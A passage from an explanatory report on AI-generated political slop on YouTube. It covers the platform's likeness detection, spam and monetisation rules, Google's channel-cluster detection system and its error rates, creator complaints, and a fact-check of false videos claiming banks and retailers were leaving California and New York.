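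A match does not automatically lead to removal. When YouTube reviews a request, it considers whether the content is synthetic or altered, whether it looks realistic, and whether viewers can identify the person. It also considers whether the video shows a public figure committing a crime, taking part in violence or endorsing a candidate, and whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI. Disclosure does not give the uploader permission to use another person's face. YouTube may give the uploader time to cut or blur the relevant part before it decides.

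Parody, satire and other material of public interest can stay up. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says this includes videos that criticise world leaders. YouTube decides what qualifies and does not publish a precise test. The exceptions matter more for a governor than for a film star, because a governor could otherwise use a privacy complaint to have criticism removed. People also disagree about whether officials should press platforms for removals at all.

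All of this concerns individual videos, but Newsom's office counted accounts. YouTube says it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy, and it lets people report a whole channel. YouTube's staff might also have reviewed a channel because of a fake Newsom and then removed it for spam. Tani's report does not give a breakdown.

In August YouTube extended the system to let enrolled people make likeness claims, which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute a claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it wasn't altered or made with AI, or that it doesn't contain the claimed content. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that YouTube added voice matching in September. Before that, the system could not find a fake of Newsom's voice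 played over a picture of a shop.

### A face and a sentence about a shop

Likeness detection can get a false story removed only if the story includes a fake face or, since September, a fake voice. For example, the thumbnail of the Wells Fargo video from New York Reports implied that Newsom had said "We are so Fucked!" If the picture was a realistic AI fake, his office could ask YouTube to remove it and would have a decent case. YouTube says the automatic search covers videos and does not mention thumbnails, so his staff might have to find the picture themselves unless it also appeared in the video.

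But the maker could replace the fake with a real photograph of Newsom looking worried and keep the same script. The system might still list the video, because it sometimes picks up real footage of enrolled people, though YouTube says such footage can't be removed under its privacy rules. The narrator would still tell viewers that the bank was leaving California, and the system doesn't check that claim.

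Makers of political videos were already working this way in the summer of 2025, when a YouTube video described Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, defeating Newsom in an argument at a congressional hearing that never took place. According to a CalMatters column (2025), the video consisted of clips of the two men with a voiceover describing the argument. It later disappeared from YouTube, but if the clips were genuine, a search for altered faces would have found none.

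The cartel video that Trump shared accused Newsom of a serious crime, but its newsreader is invented, so nobody can enrol on the newsreader's behalf. Unless the video also showed an altered likeness of Newsom, his office would have needed another rule, such as the spam policy, to have it removed.

The 700 removals are still plausible, because these channels put Newsom in so many of their titles and had a strong incentive to show him looking distraught. When YouTube removes a channel over a fake picture of him, the channel's false stories about supermarkets and car plants disappear too, but only as a side effect. This tool would not work against a channel that told the same stories over footage of car parks. Walmart could not have used it against the January video either, since YouTube does not accept privacy complaints from companies.

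## What YouTube's rules and detection systems covered by July 2026

YouTube has rules against mass-produced videos, misleading titles, undeclared AI footage and a few kinds of dangerous falsehood. A made-up story about shops closing in California can break some of these rules, usually because of how the channel produced or presented it, but being false is not enough to break them. So Walmart's best hope of getting the January video removed would have been to report the channel as spam.

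### The spam policy

YouTube's clause against automated mass production fits these channels best. YouTube gives the example of a channel whose videos all have the same background music and repetitive AI-generated images, each with an AI-generated script read aloud. YouTube allows creators to try out a new tool or post a few variations of a video.

YouTube does not say how many videos count as mass production or how different they have to be. The example suggests that writing a new script for every video doesn't help much if everything else stays the same. The example fits the cheapest faceless channels well. New York Reports, with its news clips and apparently human narrator, is a less obvious match, but YouTube still removed it. YouTube's examples are not exhaustive, and its staff can see things that viewers can't, such as who else logs in from the same place.

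The explicit mention of AI was recent. In May 2026, YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* still used older wording that banned "auto-generated content that computers post without regard for quality or viewer experience". The policies also banned posting the same content repeatedly on one or more channels. So YouTube already had grounds to act against most of these channels in January, though an owner could have argued that no two videos were the same.

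The current policy also applies to "coordinated networks of channels", which lets YouTube treat near-copies on separate channels as one operation. The policy doesn't define coordination, so it is unclear whether channels that merely copy one another would count.

Another clause covers malicious clickbait, meaning a title, thumbnail or description that tricks people into opening a video that doesn't deliver what it promised. YouTube's example is a title offering a full sports match on a video that contains only a clip. Google's *Strengthening enforcement against egregious clickbait on YouTube* gives a political example, a title announcing the president's resignation on a video that doesn't discuss one. In January 2025 YouTube said it would enforce this rule more strictly, especially for breaking news and politics, starting in India and reaching more countries over the next few months.

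Some blue-state titles clearly break the rule, such as the one about Mamdani panicking over Hilton. But the rule only covers whether the title matches the video, not whether either is true. The Walmart video matched its title because both were about 250 stores closing. Someone who invents a whole story is therefore less likely to break this rule than someone who exaggerates a real event in the title.

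A few of YouTube's other rules address tactics similar to those used in earlier years. YouTube bans cropping or filtering videos to avoid detection, a tactic similar to what the 2020 operators did with Trump's face. It also bans reposting other people's material without adding anything and posting videos made only to send viewers to another site.

YouTube may penalise violations by ending a channel's monetisation or terminating the channel. For some violations, it removes the content and gives a warning or a strike, and three strikes within 90 days can lead to termination.

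### What counts as misinformation

None of YouTube's misinformation rules forbids a false claim about a state's economy. The rules cover particular subjects and particular kinds of footage:

- voting, including wrong dates, invented eligibility requirements and calls to obstruct polling
- whether a candidate or serving official meets the legal requirements for office, such as age and citizenship
- the census
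- medicine, including vaccines, cancer treatments and, since October 2025, claims that nicotine is not addictive or harmful
- doctored footage that may pose "a serious risk of egregious harm"
- old footage passed off as a current event, if it carries the same risk

The first two come from YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies*. YouTube's log of rule changes also has a January 2025 entry banning false claims of widespread fraud, but only for three Brazilian presidential elections.

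A video claiming that Newsom had died and could no longer be governor would break YouTube's rule on eligibility, but a video claiming that he had bankrupted California or accusing his office of laundering money for cartels would not.

The rules on footage come closer to covering these videos. YouTube gives as examples a doctored video that makes an official appear to be dead, and years-old footage of a military crackdown presented as new. A false report of empty supermarkets could arguably cause panic buying, which is a real harm. But in the blue-state videos, the narrator usually makes the false claim over unaltered footage. Pictures of an ordinary bank branch are unlikely to break these rules, even if the branch is in the wrong state.

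There are decent reasons not to have a rule against false economic claims. Some companies do leave California, and YouTube's staff would have to decide whether "businesses are fleeing" is an opinion, an exaggeration or a lie. The Walmart story was unusually easy to check, but without such a rule, YouTube can act on even the easy cases only if the videos break another rule.

### Which videos can earn money

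YouTube set stricter rules for channels that wanted a share of its advertising revenue. In July 2025 it changed the name of one of these rules from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content". The rule applied to videos that looked as if they came from a template and hardly varied. A channel was acceptable if the average viewer could clearly tell that its videos differed. A channel that showed Newsom panicking about Walmart one day and Costco the next would be a borderline case, because its videos would name different companies but follow the same plot.

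In July 2026 YouTube replaced that section with three categories:

- Generic or repetitive content looks like the product of a template, or feels repetitive to someone who watches several of the channel's videos in a row.
- Unsatisfying or off-putting content relies on emotional manipulation, copies existing formats too closely, or sets out to shock people purely for views.
- AI personas on sensitive topics present themselves as human experts and give advice on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

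The second category includes YouTube's closest equivalent to a general rule against false news. Its examples include content with "deceptive or misleading imagery or narratives", such as realistic pictures that trick viewers into believing that a celebrity has died or a natural disaster has happened. An invented wave of store closures could also be a deceptive narrative. If YouTube reads the words that way, the Walmart video should have been ineligible for ad money under the new text, but it could have stayed online.

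The rule on personas is harder to apply to news. It seems to cover the invented experts that Graphika found. But an AI newsreader who says that Ford is closing a plant isn't obviously giving advice, and an actor reading an AI-written script isn't an AI persona. Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice president of trust and safety, explained the categories in a company video. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) and The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) list health, finance and law from his explanation, but politics also appears in the written rule.

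YouTube denied the crackdown that both headlines suggest. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "This is not a new policy", and Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* reports that Halprin said the same. The June 2026 version already excluded AI content made from generic templates, so the claim is credible for that category. But it contained nothing about AI experts, and its only line on untrue content was about children's videos. YouTube's reviewers may have been rejecting such channels anyway, but a creator could not have known that from reading the rules in June.

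The reviewers can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, the videos that account for most of its viewing time, and its titles, thumbnails and descriptions. They would learn a lot about many of the blue-state channels from a page of titles.

### Losing the money or losing the channel

A channel that loses monetisation stays on YouTube. Its owner can keep uploading, and the monetisation rules don't stop YouTube from recommending the videos. YouTube may withhold unpaid earnings. Under a 2023 change, an owner can reapply to the Partner Program 30 days after a first rejection or suspension and 90 days after a later one.

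Termination removes the whole channel. The owner may not use or create another one, and YouTube looks for related channels to close, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. YouTube's monetisation page describes termination as a measure for exceptional circumstances, but it is an ordinary penalty under the spam policy.

Losing monetisation may be enough to stop someone who only wants advertising money. It has no effect on a channel that has not yet qualified for the Partner Program, and very little on one that relies on donations or links to other sites. It also wouldn't deter a government running an influence operation.

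Google also forbids publishers who carry its ads from coordinating with other accounts on political content while hiding who they are. Several of the networks from earlier years fit that description fairly well. Google doesn't state in the rule whether it covers YouTube channels.

### AI labels

YouTube has labelled AI content since 2024, at first relying on creators to declare it. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened.

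Creators don't have to declare an AI-written script. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, which announced the disclosure system, already exempted scripts as a use of AI for productivity. The current exemptions also include titles, thumbnails, infographics and a creator's clone of their own voice. The rules are less clear about a ready-made synthetic voice that belongs to nobody.

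Dishonest creators have little reason to disclose that they used AI, so in May 2026 YouTube began adding labels automatically. It does this when a creator hasn't said whether they used AI and its systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use", according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). It also moved the label for realistic content to a more visible place, directly below the video player or, in Shorts, on top of the picture. Labels for animated or unrealistic content remain in the expanded description, which many viewers presumably never open.

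Creators can usually remove an automatic label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. They can't remove it if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, if a person at YouTube applied the label after a review, or if the file contains C2PA metadata, a standard record of its origin and edits. Creators who repeatedly fail to declare AI content risk having their videos removed or losing their place in the Partner Program.

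The Wells Fargo video from New York Reports probably needed no label, since it relied on existing pictures and clips. The exemption for scripts would apply even if a language model wrote every word. But an accurate report with an AI newsreader should carry a label. YouTube says a label by itself does not affect recommendations or earnings, so a channel could label every video and lose at most some viewers' trust.

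### Finding groups of channels

Checking videos one at a time is a poor way to find spam when no two files match. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, all at Google, describes the Scalable Cluster Termination System, which looks for groups of related channels instead.

It uses information about accounts and their videos. The account information includes when accounts act, how they use the platform's programming interface (which lets software upload videos automatically), and metadata left by AI tools. The researchers keep the exact account signals secret. The video information includes frames, sound, transcripts and the important words in titles and descriptions. The system also measures how fast a channel uploads and how many seconds passed between its creation and its first video.

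One component groups accounts that probably belong to the same person or run from the same script. Another looks for similar synthetic content by turning text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. Two video scripts about a supermarket leaving California can therefore match even if they share few sentences. The system treats a group as suspicious when the accounts appear connected and their content shows the same synthetic patterns.

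A language model then assesses the channels in two stages. The first stage condenses each channel's videos and behaviour into a short text summary. In the second, a model such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluates the channel from that summary, so it doesn't have to process every frame.

The researchers adapt the model with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. They also use software to improve the model's instructions. Both methods are much quicker than retraining a whole model whenever spammers adopt a new video generator.

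The system acts without human review when the model rates a channel as very likely to break the rules, and approves the channel when it is rated very likely to be acceptable. People review the cases in between.

The published test results cover three kinds of content:

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
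| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore | Approval | 72% | 95% |

For the stories with synthetic voices, 5 of every 100 violations the system automatically flagged were mistakes (95% precision), and it missed 17 of every 100 real violations (83% recall). It was less reliable when approving shock and gore, where 28 of every 100 approvals were mistakes (72% precision).

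The table does not include political news. The nearest category is synthetic-voice stories, and the researchers' example is racy fiction. They mention deepfakes of political figures only as future work. The system might do well on false reports about governors, because the channels that publish them also rely on templates and frequent uploads, but these results don't show whether it would.

### 130,000 channels on an unnamed platform

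The best-known numbers come from an abstract of the same paper by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026). In six months, the system terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels at "a major Online Video Platform", an average of 2.6 channels per cluster. If every cluster had at least two channels, at least 20,000 clusters had exactly two. Networks with dozens of channels, like the ones in Britain and Canada, must have been rare among the removals.

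The full paper doesn't contain those totals. Neither does another abstract, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), which describes a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week and no longer mentions terminations. It gives a false-positive rate (the share of innocent channels wrongly flagged) below 0.05%, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% precision in the table. For the synthetic-voice stories, both figures could hold for the same group of channels only if about 1% or fewer were spam, which seems low for channels already under suspicion. The two figures probably come from different tests.

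Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026) notes that Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube. Jim Louderback, who writes a newsletter about online video, made that link. His guess is reasonable, since Google owns YouTube and its researchers are unlikely to have this kind of account data from a competitor. Even if he is right, that does not show that the system caught any particular blue-state channel.

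Mathur and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* notes that 1% of 50,000 clusters would be 500, and that the overturn rate leaves out anyone who never appealed or who appealed and lost. At the average size, 500 clusters would contain 1,300 channels.

The system needs signs of a connection between accounts, so someone who runs a single channel, or uses separate devices and accounts for each one, would be harder to catch. In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, also at Google, acknowledge that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps", meaning they miss cases. They propose a set of AI agents that investigate suspicious groups as a human analyst would. Three agents separately study the videos, the timing and devices, and the links between channels, and a fourth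 weighs their findings. The agents can also flag videos that seem to violate the spirit of a rule but not its wording. The researchers say that early use made investigations faster, but they give no accuracy figures.

### The number of videos

People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter. According to Google's *Transparency Center*, YouTube removed about 20.7 million videos for breaking its rules in the second half of 2025, which is roughly one day's uploads.

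YouTube also removes millions of channels. Clownfish TV's *YouTube blames Southeast Asia scammers for purging over 7 million accounts* cites YouTube's enforcement report for 7,456,811 terminations between July and September 2025, and more than 12 million in the first nine months of the year. YouTube attributed most of them to spam and deception, mainly financial scams. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations* gives roughly 12 million for all of 2025, but that may be the nine-month total. YouTube now counts a channel once even if it broke several rules, so totals from different editions of the report may not be comparable.

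If the unnamed platform is YouTube, the 130,000 channels were less than 2% of the channels it terminated in a typical six months of 2025. The statistics do not show how many channels published false news. YouTube says that reviewers record the most serious violation when a video breaks more than one rule, and that anything automated systems remove as spam goes into the spam category.

In a January 2026 letter, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company was building on its existing systems against spam and clickbait to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content. Around the same time, 16 large AI channels with about 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views disappeared or lost all their videos, according to an analysis by Kapwing, a video-editing software company. They included channels about talking cats and religious figures (Gairola, 2026, *'YouTube Doesn't Allow Spam, Scams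 Or Other Deceptive Practices'*).

Kapwing is also the source of a widely repeated estimate of how much slop YouTube recommends. In November 2025 it opened a new account, looked at 500 videos that YouTube showed it, and classified about 21% as AI slop. This is useful evidence of what one new user might see, but it doesn't measure slop's share of all YouTube videos or views. A new account has no viewing history to guide recommendations, so a regular viewer might see far more slop or almost none. A second new account might also have been shown a different mix. Kapwing's staff had to decide what counted as slop, which even professional editors judge subjectively, and they didn't measure how many of the videos were political or false.

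YouTube receives so many uploads that even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many legitimate videos. If nearly all of the 20 million daily uploads are legitimate, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate videos would flag about 20,000 of them a day, or more than seven million a year. If 1% of uploads are spam and the detector catches 83% of them, it would correctly flag 166,000 videos a day, but roughly one in nine of its flags would still be wrong.

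This is a good reason to look at groups of channels first. With 16,250 candidates a week and a false-positive rate below 0.05%, the system would wrongly flag at most about eight channels a week, but each mistake could make someone lose an entire channel.

### Complaints from creators

In early November 2025, creators complained that YouTube had terminated their channels by mistake and rejected their appeals within minutes, and they doubted that anyone had read them. The popular YouTuber MoistCr1TiKaL publicised the case of a Pokémon creator who had wrongly lost a channel, according to Clownfish TV.

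YouTube replied on 13 November that it had reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels behind them. It upheld the vast majority of the terminations, reversed a handful, and said it had found no bugs. Many of the channels it refused to restore had mass-uploaded automatically generated or low-value videos. According to PPC Land, YouTube said that people review difficult cases and train the automated systems, and that it uses standard email templates because it makes so many decisions.

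The review is some evidence that most of the complaints were unfounded, although YouTube was checking its own work and looked only at people who had complained publicly. It also doesn't explain how an appeal could fail within minutes if a person had considered it. Owners have a year to appeal a termination, and YouTube reviews only one appeal per termination.

Other creators complain of losing viewers. Constantin (June 2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that people who make faceless videos entirely by hand felt that YouTube's algorithm now favoured hosts on camera. YouTube was also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale, which raised concerns about accuracy. A face on camera is a poor test of whether a person made a video. If YouTube favours faces, it harms honest faceless channels and gives slop producers a reason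 to hire actors, as the Canadian channels did in 2025.

Legitimate companies could also resemble a spam network. Outlook Respawn mentions podcast networks, children's media companies and businesses that translate videos, all of which may run several channels with the same templates and upload schedule. The Google researchers argue that looking for groups protects individuals who are experimenting with AI, but it offers less protection to a small studio with six channels.

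In October 2026 YouTube began testing a gentler procedure for some channels facing termination for spam. As Hutchinson (2026) explains in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*, YouTube locks the channel for 30 days, during which the owner can't upload but can appeal, or edit or delete the offending videos. If YouTube rejects the clean-up, the owner can still save the channel by deleting all its videos. This would help creators who broke a rule by accident, but it would also let a slop producer keep a channel, presumably with its subscribers, and start again.

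## August 2026: the channels Semafor named and what they claimed

On Wednesday 29 July 2026, the YouTube channel New York Reports had a video about Wells Fargo with nearly 300,000 views and 1,300 comments. Two days later, Semafor gave YouTube the names of this channel and several others. Before Max Tani's article came out on Sunday 2 August, a YouTube spokesperson confirmed that the company had removed the channels for spam.

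Tani named four channels: @MeganWright62, New York Reports, Tax Exodus, and one that appears in the article as both @PumpScore and Pump Scope. @MeganWright62 was the source of the Walmart video that Trump shared in January. YouTube's confirmation covered the other three and some similar accounts that the article does not identify. Semafor wrote to a Gmail address connected with New York Reports but got no reply, and the owner remained unknown.

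Tani doesn't explain how he found New York Reports. He writes that such videos are easy to find, and two of his sources worked for Newsom, whose office had been looking for them since January. The four channels are therefore examples and can't show how many others there were or how big a typical one was. He also writes that many of the accounts behind this material were among 1.6 million that YouTube removed for spam in 2025. That number is far below the totals in YouTube's own reports, so it may cover a shorter period or a narrower category.

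The removals applied only to YouTube. A month later, Tani found that clips from New York Reports were still on TikTok. Tani also found that a man who had presented some of its videos had earlier attacked Trump on another channel.

### The claims and the facts

Semafor gives view counts for three false stories, all from New York Reports. The other claims in the table come from videos that Newsom's staff had been fighting, and the article does not attribute them to particular channels.

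| Claim | Reported views | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo leaves California for Florida, taking $16 billion | Nearly 300,000 | One division was moving its head office and about 100 people to Florida |
| JP Morgan leaves New York for good | 200,000 | The bank had cut its staff in the city over ten years but kept its headquarters there |
| Target closes all its New York shops | 90,000 | No known event; Target had 108 stores in the state |
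| Kroger shuts a California distribution centre | None given | Kroger was closing 60 stores across the United States |
| Costco closes California stores | None given | Costco was buying sites for new ones |
| Shell closes California petrol stations | None given | No known event |
| General Motors and Ford close California plants | None given | Neither company had had a factory there for decades |

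### How a Florida office became a $16 billion departure

On 20 January, Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo would run its wealth-management business, which looks after rich clients' money, from West Palm Beach, Florida. The opening of the article, published in Bloomberg Law as *Wells Fargo to Move Wealth Headquarters to West Palm Beach* (2026), describes the bank as "San Francisco-based" and gives the wealth unit's revenue for the previous year as $16 billion. The video's title, "Governor of California SHOCKED as Wells Fargo LEAVES to Florida Taking 16 Billion", could have come from these details. Tani doesn't identify the Bloomberg article that the video's makers used, but this is probably the one.

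The $16 billion was the unit's revenue for one year, about a fifth of the bank's total. The executives' change of offices did not move that sum out of San Francisco.

About 100 people, mostly senior executives, were moving, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo becomes first major bank to relocate wealth operations headquarters*. Their new office had 50,000 square feet. The bank occupied roughly 630,000 square feet at 333 Market Street in San Francisco, where it planned to move its corporate headquarters after selling the old building. A spokesperson told CoStar News in late 2024 that the bank had no plans to move its headquarters out of the city.

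The hundred people may not have been Californians. iHeart's *Wells Fargo Wealth Management Headquarters Relocates To Palm Beach County* (2026) reports that the wealth business is moving from New York, while Commercial Observer's *Ross Reels In Wells Fargo* reports that it is moving from San Francisco. The bank told Fox Business that several senior leaders were relocating and that many others would stay in New York, St Louis and Charlotte, which doesn't settle the question. If the business moved from New York, the governor of California had no reason to react.

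The makers may have added the Iowa branch closure because a closing branch looks more like a bank leaving than an office lease does. The Newsom quotation in the thumbnail was invented. A viewer who saw only the thumbnail and title would have thought that the governor had an outburst, the bank was leaving and $16 billion was missing, none of which was true.

Wells Fargo did plan to cut jobs in California that winter. In December the bank gave notice that it would cut 114 jobs in Sacramento on 6 February, mostly in product support and customer service, according to Abridged's *Wells Fargo to lay off 114 employees in Sacramento in February* (2025). That is more jobs than the Florida office involved.

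### Target and JP Morgan in New York

New York Reports published "Mayor Of New York ERUPTS After Target SHUTS DOWN All Locations In New York" in March. Semafor could not establish where the claim came from. Target's annual filing lists 108 stores in New York State as of 31 January 2026, and the store directory StoreLocators has addresses for the same number, 41 of them in New York City. Semafor's correction said that Target had three stores in the city, which was also far too low.

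Target had been expanding there. Chain Store Age, a retail trade publication, reported that the company's summer 2025 openings included a store in Astoria, Queens, and its 320th store in California.

The channel's next story, "Mayor Mamdani LOSES IT After JP Morgan OFFICIALLY Exits New York For Good!", had more basis in fact. In an April letter to shareholders, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank had reduced its staff in New York City from 30,000 to 24,000 over a decade, while its staff in Texas had grown from 26,000 to 32,000. He expected the trend to continue. Fox Business' *Jamie Dimon says New York, other cities face worker 'exodus'* quotes the letter at length.

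In the same sentence, however, Dimon wrote that New York City was still the bank's global headquarters. The bank's new tower there opened in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and JPMorganChase said at the time that 10,000 people would work in it by the end of the year. JPMorganChase's *At work in Greater New York City* lists a workforce of more than 26,000 in the metropolitan area as of June 2026. That is higher than Dimon's number, presumably because it includes the suburbs.

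The bank had shrunk by a fifth in ten years, but it had not left for good, and Mamdani had not driven it away. He had not commented on the cuts when Semafor published its article.

### The closures in California

Kroger did have troubles, but they were nationwide. In mid-2025 the company decided to close 60 stores across the country after a failed merger with its rival Albertsons and the resignation of its chief executive. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Kroger is closing 60 stores* (2025) also lists labour disputes and a lawsuit over the merger among the company's troubles. Kroger, which owns the Ralphs and Food 4 Less chains, had more than 300 stores in California.

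Newsom's staff were fighting a different claim, that Kroger was shutting a distribution centre in the state. In January 2026, a blog reproduced the title and description of one such video, *California Governor in Panic as Kroger Shuts Down Major Distribution Centers*, and credited it to a Sophia Miller (Miller, 2026). The description presents the video as an investigation into how warehouse regulations drove out one of America's largest supermarket chains. But it doesn't specify the regulations, where the centres were or how many people worked in them, and Kroger's name appears only in the title. It isn't clear whether Newsom's staff reported this video or whether AI produced it.

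The Costco story was nearly the opposite of the truth. Malone Méndez (2025), writing for the property publication The Real Deal, counted 143 Costco locations in California in June 2025. The company had just bought two more sites in Orange County, one for a warehouse and one for a 40-pump petrol station. According to Gigafact's *Is San Jose on its way to having the most Costcos* (2026), San Jose residents lost a court case to keep a Costco out, which cleared the way for a sixth store there, more than in any other American city.

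The claim about Shell is harder to check, because Semafor doesn't say which stations were supposed to be closing. Real anxiety about fuel may have helped it. During the war with Iran, social media accounts spread a rumour that California had only six weeks' supply left. Ballot, in *Reports Say California Is Running Out Of Gas. Is It True?*, found that the rumour was false, though prices were high.

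The story about General Motors and Ford was the furthest from reality, since there were no plants to close. In November 2025, a social media post had made a similar claim about New York, saying that Walmart was closing 23 "neighborhood markets" in the city because of Mamdani's taxes. Malashenko (2025) explained in *Walmart Will Not Close 23 'Neighborhood Markets' Due To Mamdani Taxes* that Walmart had no stores of any kind there. Earlier versions carried a satire label linking them to Christopher Blair, a self-described liberal troll who makes up stories to provoke conservatives.

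DW, the German broadcaster, found many other posts after Mamdani's victory about officials resigning and companies withdrawing their services. So the theme was popular before New York Reports published its first video in 2026, and the makers could have taken it from existing posts rather than coming up with it themselves or with AI.

### The title formula

The titles about Walmart, Wells Fargo, Target and JP Morgan each describe a Democratic official reacting to a famous company's departure, with the reaction in capitals. The Kroger title follows the pattern without the capitals. A maker can produce a new title by changing the company or the official, for example by replacing Target with Costco and the mayor with the governor.

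Three of the four titles give the official's job instead of a name. Perhaps the makers thought more people would recognise "Governor of California" than "Newsom", or found that using the job attracted more clicks. Naming the job also makes the story about the state as much as the person.

Each title makes two claims, one about a company's departure and one about a politician's reaction. Anyone can check whether Target has closed its shops by looking for an open one, but a claim that a mayor "erupted" is much harder to check. The reaction also suggests a motive for the departure without stating one. If the governor is panicking, the viewer will probably assume that the governor is to blame, even if the company was closing branches everywhere or moving 100 executives out of New York.

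### Invented events and exaggerated ones

A viewer who doubted the Target story could disprove it in a minute. The Wells Fargo story would be harder to disprove with a quick search, because the first results might well include a headline from a respectable outlet about the bank moving its wealth headquarters to Florida. Fox Business presented the move as part of "a growing exodus of money and corporate influence" from the traditional financial centres. A viewer who read no further could easily conclude that the video was right.

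The two exaggerated New York Reports stories had more views than the invented one. Three videos are far too few to show that exaggeration draws more views than invention, especially since nobody knows how Tani picked them. Still, a maker who starts from a real article can take names, figures and a recent date from it, and Semafor's description of the Wells Fargo video suggests that New York Reports was working this way.

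The same material could have supported an accurate video. JP Morgan had moved much of its growth to Texas, and its chief executive blamed taxes. A narrator could have reported this in a few minutes, and conservative viewers might still have found it alarming.

### The debate behind the stories

People in both states were already arguing about taxes and departures. Dimon wrote that New York City had the highest combined city and state taxes on companies and individuals, and that companies had to weigh this against the city's talent. He runs a bank that pays those taxes, so he has an interest in lower ones. He also recalled that nearly half of the 125 Fortune 500 companies in the city left during the 1970s, some because of mergers but most because of the cost of doing business.

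In California the argument was about a proposed 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Fortune reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had divested from the state while it considered the tax, with Page buying property in Florida and Brin in Nevada. Russell (2025), also in The Real Deal, cites a projected state deficit of $50 billion to $70 billion for 2025–26, after a surplus of $97 billion four years earlier. Critics of the state's tax system attributed the change to its dependence on high earners and capital gains. Revenue from those sources falls when rich people leave, but it also falls when share prices drop, even if nobody moves.

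Conservative journalists made a broader case. Stepman (2026), in *Damning Reports Show How Deep New York Is Mired in Blue State Decline*, cited research that New York's share of America's millionaires, 12.7% in 2010, had since fallen more than any other state's. That is a sign of relative decline, but the number of millionaires in New York could still have grown if other states gained them faster.

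Other figures suggest that "collapse" is a poor description of California. In 2026, 69 S&P 500 companies had their headquarters there, more than in any other state and two more than a decade earlier, according to a UCLA Anderson Forecast count cited by Claremont McKenna College. But that total can rise even if firms have moved away, because other Californian companies join the index when they grow large enough.

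Famous departures such as Tesla's and Chevron's are an equally poor guide on their own. Bohn, Neumark and colleagues (2025), in *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?*, point out that companies are always arriving in the state as well as leaving it. A channel that reports only departures will make any large economy, including that of Texas or Florida, seem to be collapsing, even if every story is true.

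The cost of living also leads people to move, often within the state. Riverside and San Bernardino counties, inland from Los Angeles, gained more than 123,000 residents between 2020 and 2025, an increase of 2.7%, according to US Census figures cited by Claremont McKenna College. The college interprets this as a sign that people were leaving Los Angeles for cheaper housing further east. The growth alone doesn't prove where the newcomers came from, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone is leaving California.

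### Algorithms, rules and human-made versions

Newsom's spokesman Brandon Richards blamed the platforms' algorithms, bots, easy access to powerful AI and people who want a divided America. The view counts fit his complaint about algorithms, but Semafor had no data on how viewers reached the videos. Some may have found them through search or a link on another site, so it is unknown how many of the Wells Fargo video's 300,000 views came from recommendations.

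According to Semafor, YouTube has emphasised that it applies its rules consistently, whatever a channel's politics. The August removals are compatible with that, since mass production would count equally against a channel that attacked Republicans. But the removals gave viewers no correction, so someone who had believed the Target story would have found only that the video was gone.

The Next Web concluded that YouTube was "struggling to keep up". YouTube acted within two days of a journalist writing to it, but New York Reports had already been publishing for months. It is impossible to tell from a few channels whether this was typical, because Tani would not have found the ones that YouTube removed early.

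Tani was cautious about how new or how large the problem was. He noted that Newsom's opponents could already turn to conservative media, which had been making similar material by hand for years. Stepman's article is one example, but unlike the New York Reports videos, it has a named author and sources that a reader can look up. In an interview with Semafor, Steve Hilton, the Republican nominee for governor of California, objected to conservative media's depiction of the state as a "dystopian hellhole".

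Semafor reported that political videos also seemed to be a relatively small part of AI slop on YouTube, but gave no figure for their share. Tani recalled that before the 2024 presidential election, researchers had expected deepfakes to cause chaos, and that those fears had turned out to be largely overblown. But he thought better AI images and faster distribution were becoming a much bigger worry for politicians.

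The researcher Camille François called the origin of political slop "a complicated and fascinating topic" and referred Tani to the report she had written with Weedon and Ponak. Semafor quotes the report's suggestion that modest changes to ranking, monetisation thresholds or eligibility could alter creators' incentives without a ban on AI content. A higher threshold would probably have had little effect on New York Reports. If each of the Wells Fargo video's 300,000 views had lasted one minute, that video alone would have brought the channel 5,000 hours of viewing, more than the 4,000 YouTube then required. At two minutes each, it would also have passed the 8,000 hours required from February 2027.

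## September 2026: the network of paid actors and the company behind it

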